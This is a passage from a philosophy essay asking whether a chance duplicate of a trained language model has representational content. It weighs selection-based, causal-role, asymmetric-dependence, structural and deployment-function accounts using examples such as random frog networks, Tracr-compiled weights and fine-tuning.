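### Duplicates that do exist

None of these philosophers applies the defence to neural networks, where exact duplicates are common. A company that runs a popular language model normally runs many copies of it. If teleosemanticists denied content to every model that was not itself trained, they would fail Papineau's 2001 test, because the exceptions would far outnumber the trained originals. Their best reply is that a copied file, unlike a chance duplicate, shares in the history of its original, as a copy of *Moby Dick* does.

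Chance duplicates of very small networks are also real, or would be as soon as someone drew the numbers. One random threshold unit in eight computes AND, but that is a poor counterexample because hardly anyone thinks even the trained unit represents anything. A slightly larger network makes a better one. Imagine a simulated frog with three light-sensitive cells and three output units that send its tongue left, straight ahead or right. Each output unit adds up its weights from whichever cells are on and fires if the total is above zero. If flies appear one at a time, these nine weights make the frog snap in the right direction and in no other:

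| Output unit | Weight from left cell | Weight from centre cell | Weight from right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap left | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Snap ahead | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Snap right | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A program that picks each sign at random will get all nine right once in 2^9 = 512 attempts on average, so a million attempts should produce about 1,950 frogs that always catch their flies. Training a frog could also produce the same nine numbers. On selection-based theories, a signal from the trained frog's left cell can represent a fly on the left, while the same signal in a lucky frog represents nothing. A defender of these theories can't dismiss the lucky frogs as imaginary, because the program can produce them.

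One better reply is that the lucky frog has only the first two of Papineau's five features, so there is little objection to excluding it from the kind, though the trained frog also lacks the other three. Another is that drawing a million frogs at random, testing them and keeping the ones that catch flies is a simple form of selection, which could give the surviving frogs a function. Only the untested frogs are purely products of chance, and about 511 of them fail for each one that works.

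As networks grow, a chance match between random weights and trained ones soon becomes too unlikely to happen. Every existing model that can hold a conversation was either trained or copied from a trained one, so Papineau's 2001 defence faces no more actual counterexamples among language models than among people.

However, only improbability keeps M2 from existing, while Swampman may face a deeper obstacle. Biologists told Millikan that large molecules such as haemoglobin can't form just by the right parts colliding, because living things build them through long sequences of reactions. She considered getting around this by running the decay of a body backwards, but a Swampman who formed that way might go on running backwards, with his cells getting younger and his digestion reversed. In M2's case, the process that picks nine signs for a frog could pick 128 billion bits for a language model,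 and they could match M1's by luck alone.

If Kim is right that a theory of what representation is must hold for possible cases as well as real ones, defenders of teleosemantics can't dismiss M2 on the grounds that it will never exist. They have to say that it would represent nothing. That is easier to say about M2 than about Swampman, because few people are as horrified by deleting a file as by eating a person, and many doubt that even M1 has contentful states. A critic using M2 against teleosemantics therefore can't treat it as obvious that M2 represents things, and needs an argument like Richmond's, about what explains a system's behaviour.

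## Does explaining what a model does require its training history?

A model's weights and prompt are enough to explain why it prints a particular word, so the explanation doesn't require its training history. But to call the word a mistake, we need a standard that it fails to meet. Selection-based theories take that standard from training, which the chance duplicate M2 never had. Philosophers have proposed several other sources for the standard, and on some of these proposals M2 represents whatever the trained original M1 represents.

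### The same causes

Researchers can now explain some of a language model's behaviour by tracing what happens inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to its answer. When the model writes verse, activation patterns for a rhyming word appear before it writes the line that leads to that word. The model also uses the same patterns for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and separate machinery for each language handles only the last step.

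Suppose chance had produced a duplicate of this model. The rhyme pattern would appear at the same point, and suppressing it would change the line in the same way. If the original's line ends as it does because an earlier pattern represented the rhyme, the same explanation should hold for the duplicate. Someone who denies this has to explain the duplicate's line without mentioning content, perhaps by the arithmetic alone. But the original does the same arithmetic, so that explanation would cover its line too. Anyone who thinks content requires a training history therefore seems forced either to accept that the duplicate has content or to admit that content explains nothing about what the original does.

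Not everyone would object to the second option. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that content is part of the gloss researchers put on a theory, not part of the theory itself. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues against her that content can be part of the theory in certain circumstances, and so part of a causal explanation of how a system works. Most teleosemanticists need something like this to be true, since they think representations are real and not products of our interpretation.

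Little of the usual evidence for representation concerns a model's past. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Researchers test the first four on finished models, as they did with Othello-GPT, so only the fifth could distinguish M2 from M1.

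Richmond used two laboratories to make a similar point about brains. Critics see a mistake here that biologists call the "phylogeny fallacy", which is using an evolutionary explanation to answer a question about how something works now. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether mainstream teleosemantics commits it. He holds that any such theory must account for the present properties that make a system's states about something, as well as for their history.

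### What history does explain

The best reply is that content explains why a state causes a particular output, rather than explaining the output itself. Fred Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers an event from the cause that set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. When a visitor rings a doorbell, the press of the button is the triggering cause and the electrician's wiring is the structuring cause. We mention the wiring to explain why that button rings a bell instead of opening the garage. Dretske thought that what a state indicates is a structuring cause of behaviour, since an animal's learning connects the state to a movement because of what the state indicates.

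On this view, M1's pattern F raises the probability of "Canberra" because F tracked something during training that made "Canberra" a good answer. In M2, F is connected to "Canberra" only by chance. Both models print the same word through the same steps, but only for M1 is there an informative explanation of why the steps are arranged that way. Likewise, if both models get 870 of 1,000 facts right, M2's score is luck, while M1's is explained by its training on text by knowledgeable people.

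This reply neither gives M2 content nor makes content useless, but it means that content no longer helps with most of the questions people ask about a finished model. A researcher who wants to predict the model's next answer, or to find which activations to change to get a different one, can use the same methods on M1 and M2 and will succeed equally often.

A second reply relies again on the point that carrying information is not enough to account for error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. We naturally say that the person's visual system has misrepresented where the object is. But the wearer's visual states depend on the scene as much as anyone else's, so measuring the information they carry would not reveal the error.

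We can call the reach a mistake because the person wanted to pick the object up. M2 doesn't obviously want anything, and a complete list of the steps that led it to print "Sydney" would not include the fact that it should have printed "Canberra". The defender of history can therefore concede everything about what caused the output and still deny that M2 makes errors. To show that M2 does make errors, a theory that does without training history needs another source for the standard of correctness.

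### Roles, prospects and dependence

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacity we are trying to explain in the larger system. This is called a role function. When we explain circulation, the heart's function is to pump, but when we explain how a doctor finds it with a stethoscope, its function is to make a noise. M2's parts have all the role functions that M1's have, because each contributes to the same capacities as its counterpart in M1.

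The difficulty is explaining error. Pattern F contributes to M2's capacity to name Australia's capital. When F appears in response to a description of Brasília, it also contributes to M2's capacity to confuse two planned inland cities. M2 has both capacities, and Cummins's definition doesn't make either one the thing M2 is supposed to do. If F stopped working, it would lose one role and perhaps gain another. Under a theory of content built on role functions alone, M2's states would have causes and effects but could not be wrong.

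In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking account in which a trait has a function if it gives its owner a better chance of surviving in its natural habitat. A heart can have the function of pumping before it has helped anyone survive, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Swampman's heart would have this function from his first minute. The account also allows for failure, since a trait can improve an animal's chances in general and still fail on a particular day.

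It applies less easily to M2, because a weight file does not have to find food or avoid predators. We could say that the file survives if people keep it, and that they keep models that answer well. F would then have the function of helping M2 to answer well. But this depends on which surroundings count as M2's natural habitat. An animal's natural habitat is usually the kind of place where its ancestors lived, so the term depends partly on history. M2 has no ancestors, so a company's servers are no more natural a place for it than a disk that nobody reads.

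In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) argues that every teleosemantic theory that leaves out history faces a dilemma because of the dispositions it requires a system to have. Permanent damage shows one problem that dispositions can cause. If a memory fault stops F from ever helping M2 again, F no longer improves M2's prospects, so on a simple forward-looking account it has no function and cannot be malfunctioning. A selected-effects function would survive the damage, as the pineal gland's does.

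Jerry Fodor tried to explain error without functions of any kind. His theory, asymmetric dependence, starts from the fact that several things can activate the same concept. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, zebras and cleverly painted mules both activate someone's concept of a zebra, but the mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras stopped activating the concept, painted mules would stop too, but if the person learned to spot the paint, zebras would still activate it. The concept is therefore about zebras, and applying it to a mule is an error. Fodor meant the dependence to hold between causal connections at a given time, whatever order the person acquired them in, so Swampman can satisfy it.

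A researcher could run the same test on pattern F by altering the weights so that descriptions of Canberra no longer produced F, checking whether descriptions of Brasília still did, and then trying it the other way round. If the Brasília connection depended on the Canberra connection but not the reverse, F would be about Canberra, and its appearance for Brasília would be an error. The result would be the same for M1 and M2. Of the theories that ignore history, this one comes closest to giving an unused duplicate both content and mistakes.

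However, there are many ways to alter billions of weights. One might remove both connections and another only the first, and a defender of Fodor's theory needs a reason to prefer one of them. Text-only models raise a further problem, because Canberra affects F only through words that somebody types. The city could not produce F without the words, but the words would produce F even if the city had never existed. The connection with the city therefore depends on the connection with the words, so by Fodor's test F seems to be about the words. The test would then treat M1 and M2 alike, since neither would have content about the city.

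Goldstein and Levinstein suggest being more flexible about causes. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both. This helps M1 more than M2, because people's dealings with Canberra helped shape both M1's weights and the prompts it receives today, but in M2's case they helped shape only the prompts.

### When a likeness does some work

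A map represents a town partly because distances on the paper match distances between streets. Some philosophers think brains contain such structures. The standard example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections between cells matches the layout of the surroundings. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this match to find a short way to a goal before the rat moves.

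Iwan Williams applies the idea to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and discusses several striking likenesses. Abdou and colleagues found that prompts mentioning similar colours produce similar activations in text-only models, although the match with human colour space was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found a direction in activation space along which events lie roughly in chronological order. But likenesses are easy to find, and a likeness alone doesn't make one thing represent another. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids because of that match.

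Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits a likeness, which he divides into two questions. One is whether later processing responds to the internal structure at all. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence that it can. They found that some language models name Poland's capital by adding a list of numbers to the activations, which changes a tendency to print "Poland" into a tendency to print "Warsaw". Adding the same list in other contexts pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though the method had no effect in 37% of cases. A duplicate of the model that arose by chance would respond to the same additions and fail in the same cases.

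The other question is whether the model succeeds *because* its internal structure matches the thing in the world. The answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" then fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. In this 2025 paper, Williams follows Shea in using training to determine the task. A model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, while one that human judges have tuned for accuracy can have the task of giving true answers.

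He also proposes an experiment to find out whether a model relies on geography or on word statistics. The two usually agree, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match the true country-capital pairs more closely, then do the same for the most common pairs, and see which change improves performance more. Performance should be measured by how well the model predicts text if it is pre-trained, and by how many of its answers are true if it is tuned.

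Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They used probes to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at identifying the city's country. Williams's first reservation is that the models had only pre-training, so by his account Chen and colleagues should have scored them on prediction rather than truth. His second is that they didn't compare the effect with that of changing the match with word statistics.

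Both experiments would give the same numbers on M2 as on M1. But M2 has no training to determine which score to use. On Williams's 2025 account, M2 has the map and uses it to produce its output, and lacks only a standard of success.

Jonny Lee's "Rise of the swamp creatures" (2021) takes a mechanistic approach, on which content is part of the explanation of how a mechanism's parts produce what the system does. In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) describe when map-like representations explain something. A system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. None of these conditions concerns where the component came from. A duplicate rat that appeared in a maze by chance could meet them on its first run, provided finding the food counts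 as its task.

That proviso is easy to grant for a rat, which will starve if it never finds food, but harder to grant for M2. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini, who also work in the mechanistic tradition, explain functions as stable contributions to the goals of organisms, and they apply this to artefacts as well as body parts. On their account, a corkscrew has a function because it serves the goals of the people who use it, and if M2 has functions, it has them in the same way. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding is less demanding, as Williams notes, and lets whoever studies a model stipulate the task. M2's states could then be right or wrong as soon as someone chose to test it on capitals.

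### Content as a means of prediction

According to Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals if doing so lets us predict what it will do. The system does not need a special kind of internal state. For example, we predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and the prediction works whatever is happening in its circuits.

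M2 does as well on this test as M1, because someone who credits M2 with beliefs about Australia will correctly predict most of its answers on the subject. Errors are departures from the best overall interpretation. If M2 answers nineteen questions about Canberra correctly but answers "Sydney" to an awkward twentieth, the interpretation that makes most sense of all twenty answers is that it knows the capital and slipped.

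The obvious problem is that too many things might qualify. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deflating Deflationism* that an account as permissive as Dennett's might count very simple chatbots and chess computers as true believers. An interpreter also has to decide which world M2's text is about, because it fits any planet with the same texts as ours, including one where Peano really did teach in Bologna. Interpreting M2's sentences as true wherever possible would favour that planet over ours. An interpreter can reply that we should interpret a system in the surroundings where we find it. This seems sensible, but it relies on a fact about M2's situation that is not in its weights.

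Dennett did not regard doubles as an important test of his view. In *Get Real* (1994), he wrote that, unlike some philosophers, he does not think it matters that Swampmen are logically possible. He saw no reason why an account of belief should cover every logically possible case.

### Deployment functions

In 2026 Williams himself looked for a standard of success outside training. He presented the idea that July in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, at the annual conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Etiological functions come from a thing's causal history, and metasemantics studies what gives something its meaning or content. Rosa Cao of Stanford gave a talk along similar lines, "Alien meanings and functions without history", at the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI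 Systems* that November.

Williams points out that philosophers devised etiological functions for organisms, whereas AI systems are artefacts that people use for their own purposes. He therefore says that a system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. This reverses his earlier verdict on purely pre-trained models. If Chen and colleagues were using their models to answer geography questions, truth was the right standard for scoring the answers.

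This covers only whole systems, but content belongs to states inside them. The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of an opaque neural network can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers don't know what the components do. Nobody put pattern F into M1 for a purpose, the way a watchmaker puts in a spring to drive the hands.

Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Modern researchers found that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of such structures, but they wanted harbours that would last, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the plates. Williams concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function. More generally, if a system has the function G and one of its components contributes to G by doing F,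 then doing F is the component's function, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component.

He then sets three requirements for a theory of functions that is meant to explain content in AI systems:

- It must be normative, so that a component can malfunction. Role functions fail here, because a component that stops making its usual contribution only takes on a different causal role.
- It must allow misrepresentation. If a component's function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents.
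- It must fit the explanations that researchers actually want when they say that part of a model represents something.

Etiological functions also meet the first two requirements, so Williams's case against them depends on the third. Interpretability researchers (people who study what happens inside neural networks) usually want to predict when a model will fail, correct it, or build a better one. They judge failure by what the model is for now. Suppose judges rewarded a medical chatbot for reassuring answers, and a hospital then uses it to assess symptoms. A state that makes the chatbot play down a patient's chest pain is doing what training selected it to do. The hospital's engineers will still call it a fault, and they will explain it by identifying what the state was supposed to track but didn't.

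This is a strong case for treating use as one source of standards, but it doesn't show that training history is irrelevant to explanation. The engineers would probably find the fault sooner if they knew what the judges had rewarded. But they would be using the history as evidence about what the state does, which they could in principle also learn by examining the weights.

So if nobody designed M2 and its file sits unread on a disk, neither M2 nor its parts have a deployment function. Once people use M2 for something, it has one. If M2 prints "Sydney" after the words "The capital of Australia is", whether that is an error depends on what people are using M2 for.

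| What people use M2 for | Is "Sydney" an error? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | no fact of the matter |
| Checking answers in a quiz | yes |
| Estimating what most people would write | no, if most people would write "Sydney" |
| Writing lines for a character who is bad at geography | no |

The table also shows an awkward consequence of the view. If a quiz company and a novelist used M2 at the same time, the same pattern in the same file would have two functions, and perhaps two contents. Selection-based theories also allow identical weights to differ in content, but only between models with different pasts. Williams could accept that a component's content is relative to a use. The question "does M2 represent Canberra?" would then be incomplete unless it specified a use.

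Malfunction needs more explanation too. A component gets its function by contributing to what the system is for, so a component that never contributes would seem to have none. If F helps with 180 of the 200 prompts in which it appears, we can still say what it usually contributes and count the other 20 as failures. But suppose that M2 had one bad weight from the start, so a state that would otherwise have tracked Canberra never did. A defender of history could point to what training selected the state to do in M1. People use M2 to answer questions and it sometimes fails, but it isn't clear that any particular component has failed at its own job.

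Another difficulty is that even when M2 is in use, its weights carry no information about Australia, though its activations carry information about its prompts. M2 might therefore represent what its user is asking about without storing any information about the answer. A theory that requires only a useful likeness could allow that M2 represents more, since the likeness between its internal map and the real one helps users however it arose.

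Finally, deployment functions come from people's intentions, which already have content, so they can't explain where content comes from in the first place. Williams offers them only as an account of AI systems. They would not help Davidson's Swampman, because if he has no thoughts, he has no intentions either and can't give himself a function by deciding to use his brain.

### Weights that someone wrote

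People can also produce weights deliberately without training. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A programmer writes a short program in a simple language designed to match what transformers can do, and Tracr turns it into weights that carry out the same calculation, without using data or correcting errors.

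One such program computes, at each position in a list of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the list x, a, x, x, the first part of the compiled network marks each "x" as 1 and any other letter as 0, giving 1, 0, 1, 1. The second part gives equal attention to every position up to and including the current one and averages the marks, producing the correct fractions 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

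The program specifies which activation holds the fraction, so nobody needs a probe to find it. Hurshman's problem does not arise either, since the programmer knows what each component is for. There is also a clear standard of error. If the programmer types "y" by mistake, the network will output the wrong fraction, even though it does what the code says and no training ever favoured a different result.

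If only trained networks had content, the activation holding 2/3 would represent nothing in this compiled network, but might represent a fraction in a network that had learned to do the same calculation. This is hard to believe, and teleosemanticists don't have to accept it, since Shea counts design as a source of functions alongside evolution and learning. A compiled network was designed, though not trained, whereas the same weights drawn at random would be neither designed nor trained. Tracr is therefore a counterexample to theories that require training, but not to theories that require only a suitable history.

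### The same picture by two routes

A network's history can affect what happens inside it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture but were developed in different ways. Each network takes the position of a point in the picture and outputs its colour. Running the network on every point draws the whole picture, which is a complete record of what the network does. Each internal neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw a picture for each neuron and see how the network builds up the result.

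Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program produced variations on them. Nobody set a target at the beginning, and the networks grew new neurons and connections over many generations. Kumar and colleagues converted one that draws a skull into an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculation, then used gradient descent to train another network to draw exactly the same skull.

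The two networks produced matching pictures but represented them differently. In the Picbreeder network, neurons tended to correspond to sensible parts or regularities of the image. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation". It split a single regularity into several disconnected pieces, which interfered with things that should have been independent of them. When the researchers gradually changed individual weights, the Picbreeder network was much better than the trained one at producing meaningful variations on its picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect and that it makes them worse at generalising and learning, but their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image. They also don't claim that gradient descent always produces this result.

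The two networks produce the same output but differ inside because their pasts left them with different weights. A random draw that matched the Picbreeder network's weights would have the same tidy neurons and would produce the same variations when someone changed a weight. M1 and M2 have different histories but the same weights, so the comparison, which may seem to support the historical side, gives no reason to think that their histories make any difference to what they do.

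The experiment limits the argument from the same causes to models that match internally. If M2 had matched M1 only in its answers, it might have reached them in a different way, and an explanation of M1 might have been false of M2.

### Arguments from the wrong history

People often dismiss claims that language models have mental states by pointing to the models' origins. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the etiological strategy and find two versions of it. In the first, people argue that a model's origins explain what it says, so there is no need to appeal to a mental state. In the second, they argue that its origins rule the mental state out.

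The first version works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better, but often they don't compete. A model that learns to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has learned to predict text, and it may have done so by learning to reason. Saying that training rewarded prediction doesn't explain how the model predicts. "It learned to predict text" would also fit any output, while "it can work out what other people believe" predicts how the model will do on new tests. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy is more plausible for consciousness. A model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

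What we know about M1's training weakens its reports of feelings as evidence of consciousness. M2 prints the same reports, and its training can't explain them, because it had none. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that M2 is more likely than M1 to have feelings. Once we know that M2 has the same weights, its reports are no better as evidence than M1's, because we already know that learning to imitate such reports can produce a network with those weights.

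The second version resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about M2, though they are discussing content, not minds. Grzankowski and colleagues' main example is Bender and colleagues' 2021 claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is hard to show that a model lacks what the argument says it lacks, since a system that learns to please human judges might well learn to model what people want. They add that it is hard to show that the missing thing is necessary, given how little cognitive science has settled. They think the prospects for such arguments are "bleak".

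Only the second problem affects the case against M2. Whether M1's training included the right kind of selection is disputable, but M2, by stipulation, had no training at all. The case against M2 therefore depends on whether content requires such a history, and Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who say it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière have tried to meet that burden with their argument about error. Their argument would succeed if selection were the only possible source of a standard. If use can supply one too, the argument shows at most that an unused duplicate has no content.

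Grzankowski and colleagues suggest crediting language models with beliefs in a modest sense taken from Fodor, in which a belief is an internal state with the right causal powers and a particular content. M2's states have the same causal powers as M1's, but whether they have content is in dispute, so the proposal does not establish that M2 has beliefs.

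## Can a chance duplicate gain content through use or further training?

Most philosophers who deny that a new chance duplicate has content think it could gain some later, perhaps very quickly. They disagree about what would have to happen first. The answer may also differ for Swampman and a language model, because a brain changes with use and a weight file does not.

### What a new duplicate lacks

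According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea held in 2018 that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but can acquire it once he starts to act, learns from feedback and builds up stable patterns of success and failure.

Shea's reason is that we use content to explain why a system succeeds or fails, and nothing a brand-new duplicate does counts as success or failure. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop happens to assemble a machine that rolls along a bench and always stops at the same spot. A knock then changes one of its settings, and it starts stopping half a metre further along. Nothing about the machine determines whether it is now making a mistake or just doing something new. But suppose the first spot has a charging point, and the machine would have run down long ago if it had not kept stopping there. Stopping there is then part of the reason it still works, so stopping anywhere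 else is a failure, which we can explain by saying that the machine has misjudged its position.

Shea's account requires less history than a theory on which functions come only from evolution. On that theory, Swampman's states would have no content even after a lifetime of learning. Shea also restricts his claim to fairly simple, unconscious states, and leaves open whether a duplicate person's conscious thoughts have content from the start.

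Coelho Mollo and Millière apply Shea's answer to M2. They think that if someone fine-tuned M2 (trained the finished model further), "even a brief learning history" would begin to give its states functions that involve the world, though they do not say how brief that history could be.

Brendan Lalor is more generous in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998). He agrees that content needs a history, but the history only has to give the right kind of causal reason why a structure *continues* to be present, however it first arose. He imagines a double of himself appearing in a swamp and waving at a fly. The double follows the fly with his eyes and would stop waving if it left. The results of each movement reinforce the states that control the movement, so Lalor thinks these states are about the fly almost at once. The double needs no trial and error, just as someone who rides a bicycle on the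 first try is really riding it.

Lalor considers whether the double might gain all his content at once, as soon as enough contact ties him to one environment. Lalor rejects this because the double would then have thoughts about the American politician Pat Buchanan without ever having heard of him. Instead, Lalor thinks the double gains content piece by piece. The double represents edges after a few eye movements, and beech trees once he starts looking for one and gets some response, such as directions from a passer-by.

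Millikan and Neander objected that Swampman can't begin to learn, because learning builds on basic perceptual abilities that get their functions from evolution. He could manage only "replica-learning". Lalor replies that this arbitrarily favours evolution over other causal processes that keep useful structures in place. The objection is weaker still against fine-tuning, because a separate program corrects M2. People wrote that program to reduce errors, so it has a function even if nothing inside M2 does.

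Lalor's view favours Swampman in another respect. Swampman's brain strengthens some connections as he uses them, whereas printing "Canberra" doesn't change M2's weights. However often M2 answers correctly, its correct answers play no part in why its weights persist unless a person or program reacts to them.

Alternatively, M2 might have content before any use or further training. Systems normally acquire content through training, but perhaps a state has content because of its place between a part that produces it and a part that responds to it. Swampman and M2 have such parts, but dust that happens to spell "1+1=2" does not, so this proposal doesn't give meaning to every lucky pattern. However, it also has trouble explaining error. Shea imagines two monkeys that form by chance, one of which reaches for any grape it sees while the other reliably reaches fifteen degrees to the right. Both have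 parts that produce signals and parts that respond to them, but nothing in this organisation makes the second monkey's reach a miss. Once the monkeys have spent some time among grapes, only the first one's habit has fed it.

### A few steps of fine-tuning

Suppose M2's owner fine-tunes it on questions about capital cities and rewards true answers. M2 already answers as well as M1, so the training may have little to correct. Can training give a state a function without changing that state?

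The single threshold unit shows that a chance duplicate can gain content through further training. Suppose a unit gets the weights for AND by luck and then goes through the simple training program. Flipping either input weight causes one mistake, and flipping the bias causes three, so the program leaves all three numbers unchanged. But the bias is now −1 partly because the alternative produced more mistakes when the program tested it, which is the kind of reason that selection-based theories require.

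Gradient descent is less straightforward, because it does not try alternatives. In the earlier model, with one weight w and an input of 1, the slope is zero if w happens to be 1. If we add a second weight, v, whose input is always 0, its slope is also zero, whatever its value. A training step then leaves both weights unchanged, although w affects the answer and v does not.

The weights w and v behave differently when something disturbs them. If noise raises both by 0.2, the next two steps (with a step size of 0.25) bring w back to 1.1 and then 1.05, but v keeps the added 0.2. Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step. In that case v fades towards zero, while w stays close to 1 because training corrects the error that the shrinking causes. So even a brief learning history has to be long enough for training to correct a weight or hold it in place.

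It also matters which numbers the training can change. Developers often freeze a model's weights and train a small addition to them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, studied LoRA, a common method of this kind. They split its effect on the activations into a part the same for every input and a part that varied. Across 18 language models and 26 benchmarks, the constant part alone preserved 85% of the adapted behaviour.

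Gröger and colleagues then trained only a constant part, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, whatever the prompt. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. They conclude that the original model usually has the capacity already and that the shift makes the model use it. The constant part preserved least, 74%, for arbitrary rules such as a letter cipher, which a model can learn only from the new data.

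Such a shift would improve M2 exactly as much as M1, although training never changed M2's original weights. Strictly, only the shift persists because of its results, since the frozen weights would have been the same whatever happened. But the shift may persist because it activates pattern F when a prompt describes Canberra. F would then appear for a reason, much as a beach stone kept as a paperweight has a function that the sea didn't give it. This is a reasonable case that the patterns the shift activates have gained content, but it doesn't apply to the patterns behind M2's answers on subjects the training never covered.

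### Learning within a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which prompts paired colour words with points in a standard colour space, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100]. The model had to learn the mapping from a few examples, and whether it placed a word correctly depended on the colour.

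Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model in this situation infers the task and then favours activation patterns that suit it. They cite von Oswald and colleagues, who found in 2024 that transformers trained to predict sequences developed a form of gradient descent within their calculations. If that is a kind of selection, M2 might gain functions during a single prompt.

Unlike a list of examples, a conversation can include feedback on what M2 has done. If the user replies "yes" to good answers and "no" to bad ones, those replies stay in the prompt and affect what M2 prints next. Some patterns may then recur because they led to approval earlier. Any content they gain this way is short-lived, since it depends on a record that M2 loses when the conversation ends.

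The replica-learning objection has more force here than against fine-tuning. In a prompt, M2's own weights do the correcting, and nothing ever selected those weights for learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training favours weights that can pick up new tasks, because this helps a model predict varied text. On that view, if both models draw the same wrong lesson from an example, only M1's weights have failed at their function, since M2's weights have no such function. The user's replies can still supply a standard for M2's answers, so the objection does not rule out this route completely.

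We also can't assume that a prompt would affect M2 the way fine-tuning would. Gröger and colleagues found that in-context learning depends more on changes that vary with the input than LoRA fine-tuning does. The constant part of in-context learning's effect also pointed in a direction almost unrelated to LoRA's.

### Being kept because the answers were good

Suppose a library installs M2, reviews its answers every month and keeps it because they are good. M2's weights never change, but it remains on the library's computer because of what it has done. That seems to meet Lalor's requirement, at least for the file as a whole.

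Shea sets a stricter condition. He points out that a leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the hose's function. To exclude such cases, he says that contributing to survival gives rise to functions only in organisms, which constantly rebuild themselves. M2 is not an organism, but neither is the self-recharging machine on the workbench that Shea uses to show how functions arise, so this restriction may be stricter than his own reasoning needs.

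The library differs from the hose because the librarians compare M2's answers with a standard and would delete the file if it did badly. But they keep or delete the whole file, so if nobody asks M2 for recipes, the states that produce its terrible recipes survive along with those that produce its good geography. Shea similarly argues that survival preserves everything an organism is disposed to do, while learning strengthens the particular behaviour that worked.

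A defender of this route can answer that the librarians kept M2 only because of its geography answers, just as hearts exist only because they pump. However, natural selection acted on many hearts that pumped better or worse, while the library has one file and has never seen how it performs without pattern F. The library's reviews are good grounds for saying that M2 as a whole has the function of answering geography questions, but much weaker grounds for assigning a function to any single pattern.

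This route also differs from giving M2 a deployment function, which requires only that people use it for a purpose. M2 could have this function on its first morning, before the librarians had reviewed anything. The two functions could conflict if the librarians installed M2 to give true answers but kept it because visitors found it charming. Its deployment function would then be accuracy, while its record of survival would support a function of charming people.

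### Finding a network by random search

Someone could also obtain a network by drawing sets of weights at random until a set works. For a threshold unit that has to compute AND, this takes eight draws on average. As with the simulated frogs, testing the draws and throwing away the failures is a simple form of selection. Under selection-based theories, the unit can therefore gain a function as soon as it passes the test, although it had none a moment earlier.

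M2 does not already have a function just because a philosopher picked it out from all the possible weight files. That choice explains why we are discussing M2, but not why M2 exists in the story, where the weights would have come out the same whether or not they worked.

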